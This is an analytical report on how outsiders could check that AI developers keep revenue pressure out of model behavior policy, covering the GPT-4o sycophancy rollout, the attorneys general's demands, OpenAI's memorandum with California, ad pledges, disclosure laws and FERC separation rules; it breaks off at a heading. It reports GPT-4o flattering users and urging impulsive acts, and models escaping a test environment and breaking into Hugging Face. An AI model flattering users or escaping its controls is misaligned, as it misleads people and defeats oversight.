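# How outsiders could verify that an AI developer keeps sales out of its behavior-policy decisions

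## What an outsider would have to check

An AI developer's behavior policy is the rules and training targets that determine what its models refuse, allow and encourage. It covers how much a chatbot will explain about explosives, how bluntly it tells someone that a business plan is bad, and whether a company building a companionship app on the model may switch on sexual content. A behavior-policy team writes the rules and decides on exceptions. Other employees sell the model, and their customers sometimes want answers that the rules forbid. A developer can promise a separation of functions, an arrangement that keeps the sellers' interests out of the policy team's decisions, but outsiders can't tell from the promise alone whether it is kept. A verifier (any outsider who checks such a claim, whether regulator, monitor, auditor, assessor or researcher) must first work out which facts would make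 it true.

Part of the policy is public. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how ChatGPT and the company's other models should behave, combines fixed platform-level rules with defaults that users or developers can override. For example, a fixed rule prohibits helping a user with a bomb, but a user who asks for a roast normally gets one despite a default against abuse, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. The company also says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

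Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and dozens of people have written parts of the text. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and other functions give input before what OpenAI calls "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves it. OpenAI says it involves many people because no one person can keep all the behaviors, the training process and the consequences in mind. That is a fair reason, but the process also includes product staff by design, and OpenAI does not name the approvers in its account.

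The written document is only part of the policy. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The choice of signals and their relative weights shapes how the model behaves. Whoever sets those weights is therefore making behavior policy without changing the Model Spec.

Two groups of customers put pressure on these decisions. In the consumer business, the pressure comes through growth. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues could not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate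 at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

A single large buyer can ask a developer to loosen its limits on a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give the US government permission to use them for every lawful purpose, a term that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The dispute was more about permitted uses than trained refusals, but it shows that refusing a large buyer's request can put sales at risk.

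### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly frank account of how this happened.

The trouble began in training, when OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favor the more agreeable answer. It also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

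OpenAI's review then missed the sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used in the launch decision measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results, the users seemed to like it. But some in-house testers, whose job is to spend time with each model and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends, had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched because of the positive user signals, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It patched the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began a full rollback the next day.

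Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return daily to the winning version. Three said that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. OpenAI said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. The two accounts may be compatible, since a worry in a chat channel is not a formal flag, but they leave different impressions of how much the decision-makers knew, and an outsider cannot settle that from published material.

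The case shows growth metrics influencing a release, but neither version has a sales team giving orders. Even that influence has an innocent reading, since users' preferences are evidence of quality, the testers' objection was vague, and the company had no measurement to back it up. The rollback involved a different trade-off. OpenAI went back to a March version because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, also seemed to count the March version among the "too sycophant-y" ones.

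A verifier should still be concerned that the model became more sycophantic even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and that rule had not changed. It should also concern them that the people with the relevant expertise could give their views but could not stop the launch.

### How sales influence travels

Sales influence is any effect of expected revenue on a behavior-policy decision, and it seldom takes a direct order. The most obvious route is the reporting line, since someone who writes the rules under a manager responsible for revenue will learn what that manager wants without being told. Bonuses and promotions that depend on commercial results work in much the same way.

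Checking only for revenue targets would miss most of the GPT-4o story, because the metrics that mattered there were approval and return visits. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, citing competitive pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. An employee with that goal has no revenue target but still has strong reason to dislike a rule that sends users away. Staff who own shares in the company also gain from its sales, whatever their bonus plan rewards, and no reorganization removes that incentive.

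Budgets and launch deadlines affect what the team can find out. About two weeks before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, according to a Financial Times report cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The cut may not have caused the failure, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and more time on the existing tests might not have helped. But when a team cannot finish its review before the launch date, the launch can go ahead without anyone hearing the objections the team would have raised.

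Informal contacts are harder to see. When an account manager messages the author of a rule, or two people talk over lunch, they leave a partial record or none. Exceptions for large customers combine every kind of pressure in one decision, with a named buyer and a known sum. The government's demand on Anthropic was of this kind and happened to become public, though most such requests presumably don't.

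In December 2025 a group of US Attorneys General (2025) asked AI companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". A demand this general is nearly impossible to check, so it has to be broken into claims specific enough to be shown false.

| Channel | Claim a verifier could check | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | No one with a revenue, usage or retention target can approve or veto a refusal rule. | The same person's name on a rule approval and on a growth goal |
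| Pay | No bonus or promotion on the behavior-policy team depends on sales, usage or retention. | A bonus plan or performance review that rewards any of them |
| Budget | No head of a revenue unit can cut the team's staff, computing power or testing time. | A cut that a product executive ordered |
| Contacts | Sales and product staff raise requests about rules only through a logged channel. | A private message about a pending rule, with no entry in the log |
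| Launch deadlines | The team can hold a launch until its review is complete, however well the A/B tests went. | A release that went out over an unresolved objection |
| Exceptions for large customers | Any customer with the same need and the same safeguards gets the same exception. | Matching requests with different answers, where the larger account got the yes |
| Shared chief executive | Whenever the chief executive overrules the team, a written reason goes to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. | An override that left no record |

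Here, "rule" has to include reward signals and their weights. Otherwise a company could technically satisfy the first claim and still repeat the GPT-4o update.

### Where every internal separation ends

The claim about the chief executive has to be weaker than the others. The other claims are that one branch of a company is kept separate from another, but the chief executive is responsible for both revenue and how the model behaves.

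In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. The company would delay other initiatives, including advertising, to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025), which drew on other outlets' reporting. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Altman wanted "better use of user signals". Futurism interprets this as doubling down on user feedback even at the risk of more sycophancy, but "better" could just as well mean more careful. Either way, one person set the priority for the whole company, and separating sales from behavior policy at lower levels would not have changed it.

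A body above the chief executive helps only if it can prevail in a disagreement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in the company's governance. At the top of a developer, then, a verifier can hope to establish whether overrides leave a record and who can read it, but no inspection could establish that a chief executive never had revenue in mind.

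### Information and influence

A behavior-policy team that never heard from customers would write bad rules. A hospital might find that the model refuses ordinary questions about drug doses, or a security firm might find that it won't discuss a flaw the firm has to fix. Sales staff will often hear about such problems first. Even the thumbs-down clicks that helped cause the trouble in 2025 are useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

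A company can distinguish what a customer needs from what the customer is worth. "Nurses cannot get dosing information" is a reason that holds equally for someone who pays nothing, while "This account renews in March" applies only to a paying customer. The company can build this distinction into its procedure by having sales staff submit needs in writing, without the size of the contract, and having the team record a reason that would also hold for a free user. This doesn't fully hide a customer's value, since anyone can guess that a hospital chain or an army pays well.

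Inferring the motive from the finished rule is much harder. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI labels an answer that provides the plan as compliant and one that opens with ethical questions as a violation. It defends this on the grounds of intellectual freedom and not judging the user, which is a respectable argument, but the compliant answer is also the one a paying customer would prefer.

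OpenAI's rules on sexual content have the same ambiguity. Around 2020, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and the staff argued over the risk to lonely users who had grown dependent on it. Some held that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. By late 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, OpenAI was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The published facts are consistent with the argument for adult freedom having finally won, but also with commercial pressure, since users were complaining that the newer, safer model felt cold and the company was chasing growth.

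### Structure, process and outcome

Evidence about any of these claims concerns structure, process or outcome. Structure means the standing arrangements, such as who reports to whom, who holds a veto and what earns a bonus. Process means what happened in particular decisions, including who spoke to whom, what objections came up, and who overruled them and why. Outcome means the results, which include the text of the rules, the model's behavior, and any bias toward revenue that a statistical test could detect in them.

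In the GPT-4o case, structure, process and outcome would have given a verifier different impressions. OpenAI's structure would have looked respectable in April 2025, with a public policy against sycophancy, a specialist team and a multi-stage review before launch. Its process would have looked worse, because OpenAI gave more weight to an A/B test than to the specialists' doubts. The outcome, flattery, was obvious to ordinary users within a couple of days, but they could not have told from it alone whether the cause was a commercial motive, a bad metric or an accident of training.

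Auditors also distinguish between a control's design and its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would work when people follow it, and it operates effectively if it did work over a given period. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, which is evidence of design. Evidence of operation would be a model that tested well with users and that the product side wanted to release, but that OpenAI held back because of its behavior.

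If nobody has used a veto for a year, it may be that no conflict arose, or that the team has learned not to try. A verifier would want to know how many hard cases had tested the control before giving credit for a clean record.

### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose a verifier goes in and finds no breach. How far should that clean report move an outsider who had doubts? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

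posterior odds = prior odds × P(clean if separated) / P(clean if not separated)

Odds are the probability that the functions are separate divided by the probability that they are not, so a 50% probability means odds of 1. The fraction is how many times more likely a clean report is if the company keeps sales out than if it doesn't.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose a strict verifier gives a clean report to 95% of companies that separate the functions and 40% of those that don't. If an outsider starts with a 50% belief that a company separates them, a clean report raises the odds to 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, which is a belief of about 70%. If a lenient verifier instead passes 99% of the companies that separate the functions and 90% of those that don't, a clean report raises the odds only to 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, which is a belief of about 52%. The lenient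 verifier wrongly fails fewer companies, but its clean reports provide almost no evidence that a company separates the functions.

About nine clean reports from the lenient verifier would move the outsider as far as one from the searching verifier, but only if the nine were independent. Nine annual visits by the same people using the same checklist would not be independent, because those people would probably miss the same things each year. The outsider's initial confidence also matters. A skeptic who began at 20% would end at only about 37% after a clean report from the searching verifier.

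By contrast, a report of a breach would be nearly as damning from the lenient verifier as from the searching one. On the same invented numbers, and again starting from 50%, it would lower the outsider's belief to about 9% if it came from the lenient verifier and about 8% if it came from the searching one. But the lenient verifier would report a breach in only about one case in 18, compared with one in three for the searching one.

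Most of the work in verification is reducing the chance that a company passes without actually keeping sales out of its behavior-policy decisions. That chance depends on what the verifier is allowed to examine, who chooses the sample of decisions, and how long the company has to prepare. A verifier who reads only the organization chart will pass almost any company whose chart shows sales as separate.

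## What AI developers have promised and what outsiders can see now

In December 2025, 42 Attorneys General of US states and territories signed a letter asking 13 AI companies to keep revenue out of safety decisions. The recipients included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with makers of companion apps such as Replika. That request was the sixth of the letter's 16 demands and was one sentence long.

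The next two demands are more specific. The seventh would require each company to name executives responsible for product releases and for sycophantic and delusional outputs, and to judge its staff and leaders on safety outcomes "instead of just user growth or revenue". The word "just" means growth and revenue can stay in the bonus plan alongside safety, so a developer could comply and still pay its behavior-policy team partly for retaining users.

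Under the eighth demand, independent auditors would examine the models, and state and federal regulators could review the audits. Academics and civil-society groups could test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. These checks all concern what a model does, so an auditor could show that a chatbot flatters people without learning who wanted it to. The attorneys general therefore asked for a separation without asking for any way to check it. Their ninth demand comes a little closer to providing one. After detecting sycophantic outputs, a company would publish the specific changes it made to its training data, evaluations and fine-tuning (the later training that shapes behavior). Outsiders could then see that a reward signal had changed, but they would still have to guess why.

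The letter has no legal force. Its signers "respectfully urge" the companies to act, and they warned that inadequate safeguards might violate existing laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's safety. Their leverage comes from those laws, but none of them requires the separation itself.

The attorneys general wanted commitments by January 16, 2026. The Epoch Times' *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* reports OpenAI's statement that it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns. OpenAI also described how it trains ChatGPT to respond to distress, but did not mention revenue. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies had not responded by publication. None of the 13 companies appears to have published a formal answer. The letter asked for replies by email, so the states may have received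 some that are not public.

State officials have since turned to Congress and the courts. In September 2026 a coalition of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a law under which experienced leaders would make critical safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI the next month over the safety of its products, particularly for young users, as Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) reports. In a lawsuit, a court can at least compel a company to hand over documents.

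California, where most of the 13 companies have their offices, did not sign the December letter. Six weeks earlier it had made its own agreement with OpenAI.

### The memorandum between OpenAI and California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of California and Delaware both had a role in reviewing the plan. In a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object, relying on a list of commitments from OpenAI. Delaware obtained much the same commitments after a review of more than a year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints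 the corporation's directors and can remove them. Neither OpenAI nor California can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

Paragraph 8 comes close to a legal ban on sales influence. It commits OpenAI to a charter under which the corporation's directors, when they deal with safety and security, may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On its face this is stronger than the attorneys general's sixth demand, because it prohibits the motive itself and not just a reporting line. But it applies only to directors and members of the board's safety committee, and the employees who added thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training were far below that level. It is also very hard to enforce, because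 votes and minutes seldom show why directors made a decision.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 are about power, which is easier to observe. Under paragraph 9, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has a contractual right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair cannot be a director of the corporation but may attend all its board and committee meetings, and receives whatever safety information the corporation's directors get. Paragraph 11 lets the committee require precautions up to and including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can therefore stop a launch that tested well with users, but only if the problem reaches it in time, and an update that makes a chatbot more flattering might never reach it.

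Under paragraphs 14 and 15, at least one director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and most of the corporation's directors must be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgment. The corporation's board itself decides which relationships could. Another clause puts executive pay under a committee of independent directors, but the memorandum doesn't limit what bonuses may reward.

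Paragraphs 17 to 20 of the memorandum cover the information outsiders get about OpenAI. The corporation must publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, but the memorandum doesn't specify what else the report must contain. The corporation's senior staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its own rights or a headquarters move out of California. The Attorney General can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that need this notice, which do not include model releases.

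The memorandum does not provide for an independent monitor or require any executive to sign a yearly statement that the directors kept stockholders' interests out of their safety decisions. OpenAI did assert at the signing that its representations were accurate, but that assertion covered a structure nobody had yet operated. The Attorney General's staff may well ask hard questions at the quarterly meetings, but the public doesn't hear the answers.

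### What counts as "safety and security"

The approval right and the ban on weighing stockholders' interests both depend on the phrase "safety and security," which the memorandum never defines. The phrase surely covers a rule against helping someone build a bomb, but it is much less clear whether it covers rules about flattery, erotic conversation, or how a chatbot talks to a lonely user.

There is a decent argument for a broad reading. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which could easily include the choice of reward signals. In the December letter, Delaware's Attorney General and others treated sycophancy as a danger to the public and connected chatbot outputs with several deaths. On a narrow reading, safety covers the extreme dangers in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, such as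 help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Paragraph 12, a separate promise to reduce risks to teenagers and others, fits either reading. It could be an example of what safety means, or a sign that ordinary harms to users needed their own clause.

If the narrow reading is right, most of the behavior policy described so far falls outside paragraph 8, and directors may weigh revenue when deciding it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, points out that OpenAI has never publicly said how it interprets the phrase. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

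### The first year under the memorandum

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that requests for more information had delayed others. He also said there had been no pushback.

This sworn testimony is evidence of operating effectiveness and counts for more than any clause in the memorandum, but it is limited. In the portion that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what concern. OpenAI may not have pushed back because it defers to the committee even when a delay is expensive, or because these two delays cost it little. The public learned of the delays only because a former co-founder sued.

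In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the commitments and rated five as compliant. Public documents show compliance with four of these, such as those on the location of the headquarters and the text of OpenAI's charter of principles. The evidence for the fifth is Kolter's testimony. It rated another eight as "presumed compliant", which generally means that no public information contradicts compliance. The table lists the commitments most relevant to sales influence.

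| Commitment | Rating by Not For Private Gain | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Directors weigh only the mission on safety (paragraph 8) | Potentially noncompliant | Written reasons for contested decisions |
| Committee has an approval right (9) | Presumed compliant | The contract |
| Chair can attend the corporation's meetings (10) | Presumed compliant | A record of attendance |
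| Committee can halt releases (11) | Compliant | The models, dates and reasons |
| Second director on the nonprofit's board alone (14) | To be determined | Nothing, after an appointment on September 9 |
| Majority of independent directors (15) | Potentially noncompliant | The board's test of independence and its finding on each director |
| Annual public report (17) | To be determined | The report |
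| Regular meetings with the Attorney General (18) | Presumed compliant | Dates and agendas |

The rating on paragraph 8 is the most serious and the least certain. It rests mainly on the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the escaped agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. That looks like poor judgment and perhaps haste, but it doesn't show that any director had stockholders in mind. The coalition does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, California's Attorney General has opened an investigation into the incident.

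The committee's apparent lack of staff is a more telling weakness. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the known ones work on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A few part-time directors could review a major release if someone brought it to them, but they could hardly follow changes in reward weights or notice which customers get exceptions.

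Several directors also run companies that buy from OpenAI. Taylor leads Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo leads Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are both enterprise customers. Unlike a shareholder, a customer may care less about OpenAI's profits than about what the models will do for its own business. Paragraph 8's exclusion of "any other interest" covers that interest too, but again only on safety and security. There is no public evidence that any of these directors has sought a change to a rule, and a bank might even prefer stricter rules.

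The second nonprofit-only director was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who joined the board and the committee on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. His appointment met the requirement and gave the committee a member who can evaluate technical claims. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the timing as public relations after the Hugging Face affair. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices and that people should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

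OpenAI's first annual report on its mission should have provided some of that. The report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but by early December it had drawn no visible press coverage, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it. Not For Private Gain had asked that it cover the meaning of "safety and security", each time the committee used its authority, the committee's staff and funding, and the test for whether a director is independent. Those four items would let outsiders fill in several rows of the table.

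### Promises about advertising

OpenAI has also made promises to its users. On January 16, 2026, the same day as the attorneys general's deadline, it announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes a principle called "answer independence": "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also said that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

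Ads began to appear in ChatGPT on February 9 for adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription. By August they had reached Britain, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's system chooses an ad by comparing what advertisers have submitted with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. Someone looking for recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI promises that no information flows from the ad back to the conversation.

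That promise is clearer than most, and breaking it would leave traces. If a meal-kit company's ad campaign made ChatGPT more likely to recommend meal kits, someone could in principle measure the difference. But the promise only covers ads' influence on answers, so sales could still influence behavior policy without breaking it. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep asking follow-up questions whenever a user mentions shopping, it would create more places for ads without any advertiser affecting an answer. OpenAI also currently keeps ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, and a company under pressure might come to prefer models that steer users toward topics that earn ad revenue.

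The promise about time spent is similarly narrow. A company could optimize for return visits or daily active users, as OpenAI did in 2025, without optimizing for time spent.

Another of the ad principles affects paragraph 8 of the memorandum. OpenAI says its pursuit of advertising always supports its mission, because ads pay for wider access to AI. This is partly right, since serving free users costs money. But if revenue serves the mission, a director who may consider only the mission can still consider revenue, which makes the ban on weighing stockholders' interests much weaker.

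OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its consumer trust metrics, and it offered this as evidence that the principles work. But users can't notice a slant in an answer when they have nothing to compare it with, so their continued trust is weak evidence that the answers are independent. Neither announcement provides for an outside check. The pledge creates some legal risk for OpenAI, because consumer-protection law prohibits deceiving customers, but a regulator would first need a reason to suspect that the pledge is false.

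Anthropic took a simpler position in February 2026, when it pledged to keep ads out of Claude and advertisers' influence out of its answers. Anyone can check for ads by using Claude. The pledge rules out advertisers as customers, but Anthropic still sells to subscribers and large businesses. Google already sells ads in its AI search features. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini app, but this did not commit the company to keeping them out.

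Neither Google nor Anthropic has a counterpart to OpenAI's memorandum. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the three companies' legal structures. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, while Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. She concludes that all three companies resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. Her conclusion is about their conduct as a whole, so it doesn't show outsiders whether money influenced any particular rule.

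### What the disclosure laws reach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors and what internal governance practices ensure that it carries out the framework. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A separate part of the law protects employees who report certain dangers.

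The false-statement rule could cover sales influence in a few cases. If a developer falsely said that its commercial staff had no say in releasing a model capable of serious cyberattacks, that would plausibly be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The same lie about a flattering or erotic chatbot would fall outside the law. SB 53 also gives a company no reason to make such a statement, because its description of governance practices does not have to include who reports to whom or what earns a bonus.

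A company that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. The framework therefore gives outsiders a written commitment to check the company's conduct against. In February 2026 a watchdog group used the law to accuse OpenAI over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the accusation. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the new one, which has more legal force behind it, makes weaker promises. Under the older document OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations, whereas under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The older document applies to models in internal use, and the new one largely to models that OpenAI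 releases.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will add little on this point because, like the California law, it addresses catastrophic harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to that law. Large developers will have to publish a similar framework, including their governance practices, and report safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours.

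The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further into a company's internal workings. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognized way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. In the safety and security chapter, signatories agree to define who oversees systemic risks, who manages them and who provides assurance, and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include giving staff who assess risks enough independence, and the right incentives, to do so without bias.

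Of the three texts, only the code touches on pay and pressure, and a verifier could base questions on it. But its passage on incentives is an example of good practice, so a signatory could meet the commitment in other ways. Companies send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most. The Commission can demand more under the AI Act itself. The code is also limited to systemic risk, which includes weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation might cover a chatbot that steers the beliefs of millions of people, but the term would be hard to apply to a chatbot that tells one person his bad business plan is brilliant.

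### Assessors inside OpenAI

Since November 2026 a few outsiders have had much more access than any of these laws provides. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the project, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different stages of training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether training encourages this.

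Someone checking for sales influence would want much of the same material, because the code and training records contain the reward signals and their weights. But the assessors are studying the models' motives, and OpenAI has not announced any assessment of its own commercial motives.

Their access to people is much more limited, although Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more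 employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. The current access may be enough for studying a model, but being unable to read Slack would be a serious limitation when checking for sales influence, because the early doubts about GPT-4o's sycophancy were in a Slack channel.

Apollo has more freedom to publish than these restrictions might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, where he welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits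 its conclusions.

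## Publishing reporting lines and contacts between functions

The least intrusive request is for the company to publish who makes behavior-policy decisions, whom those people report to, and who has moved between sales and behavior policy. Virtually every policy against conflicts of interest includes some form of disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*. A published page can't prove that the functions are separate, since the company writes it. But it commits the company to statements that a competitor or an employee may know to be false, so its value depends on who reads it and what consequences the company faces for a false entry.

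Since 1988, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has used detailed rules, called the Standards of Conduct, to keep American energy companies' transmission staff apart from their sales staff. A utility that owns high-voltage lines often sells power too, and competing sellers need the same lines to reach their customers. The staff who run the lines know which ones are out of service and decide whose requests for access to grant. If they tip off the colleagues who sell power, competitors lose trades without learning why. Pipeline companies that also sell gas have the same conflict.

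Like the line operators, a behavior-policy team controls something customers want and works alongside people who profit from a favorable decision. But FERC worries mostly that operators will pass information to sellers, whereas at an AI developer the worry is that sellers will pressure the people who write the rules.

### What an energy company has to post

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Conduct* (2022), marketing staff, meaning those who sell power or gas wholesale, cannot run transmission, and transmission staff cannot do marketing. People belong to one of these groups only if they do its work "actively and personally" from day to day. The company must post on its public website:

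- the names and addresses of affiliates that employ marketing staff, and a list of facilities the two groups share
- the job titles and job descriptions of its transmission staff
- the name, old and new titles, and transfer date of anyone who moves between the groups, for 90 days
- its written procedures and the name of its chief compliance officer
- any waiver of its tariff (its published terms of service) in favor of an affiliate, within one business day, unless FERC itself approved the waiver
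- any improper disclosure of transmission information to marketing staff, immediately

The company must update the page within seven business days of any change. It doesn't have to post anyone's pay, and the only staff it has to name are the compliance officer and the people who transfer.

A separate "no-conduit rule" prohibits go-betweens from passing confidential information to marketing staff. Suppose a line operator tells a company lawyer about an outage. The lawyer does no marketing and may need to know. If the lawyer then tells a power trader, the lawyer has broken the rule, and so has the company if it used the lawyer as a channel. FERC's 2008 revision, *Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers*, calls this rule at least as critical as the separation itself. FERC had also proposed to prohibit marketing staff from receiving such information from any source. Companies objected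 that a trader might hear something at an industry meeting without knowing it was confidential. FERC dropped the proposal because it would be hard to tell who had received information knowingly, so the duty falls on the person who shares the information.

After a leak, the company normally has to publish the leaked information. If the leak involved a customer's confidential data or sensitive details of infrastructure, the company posts only a notice that a leak occurred. Some companies complained that publishing the information would help their competitors, and FERC replied that it would put all competitors on equal terms. This remedy works well because it removes the unfair advantage as well as exposing the breach. An AI developer has no equivalent, since publishing a salesperson's message about a pending rule would expose the pressure but not undo its effect on the person who read it.

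The two groups may discuss a specific request for service and exchange information needed to keep the system running. The company must record the second kind of contact when it happens, or soon afterwards in an emergency, and keep the record for five years. FERC can demand these records, but the public has no right to see them.

### How the organizational charts disappeared

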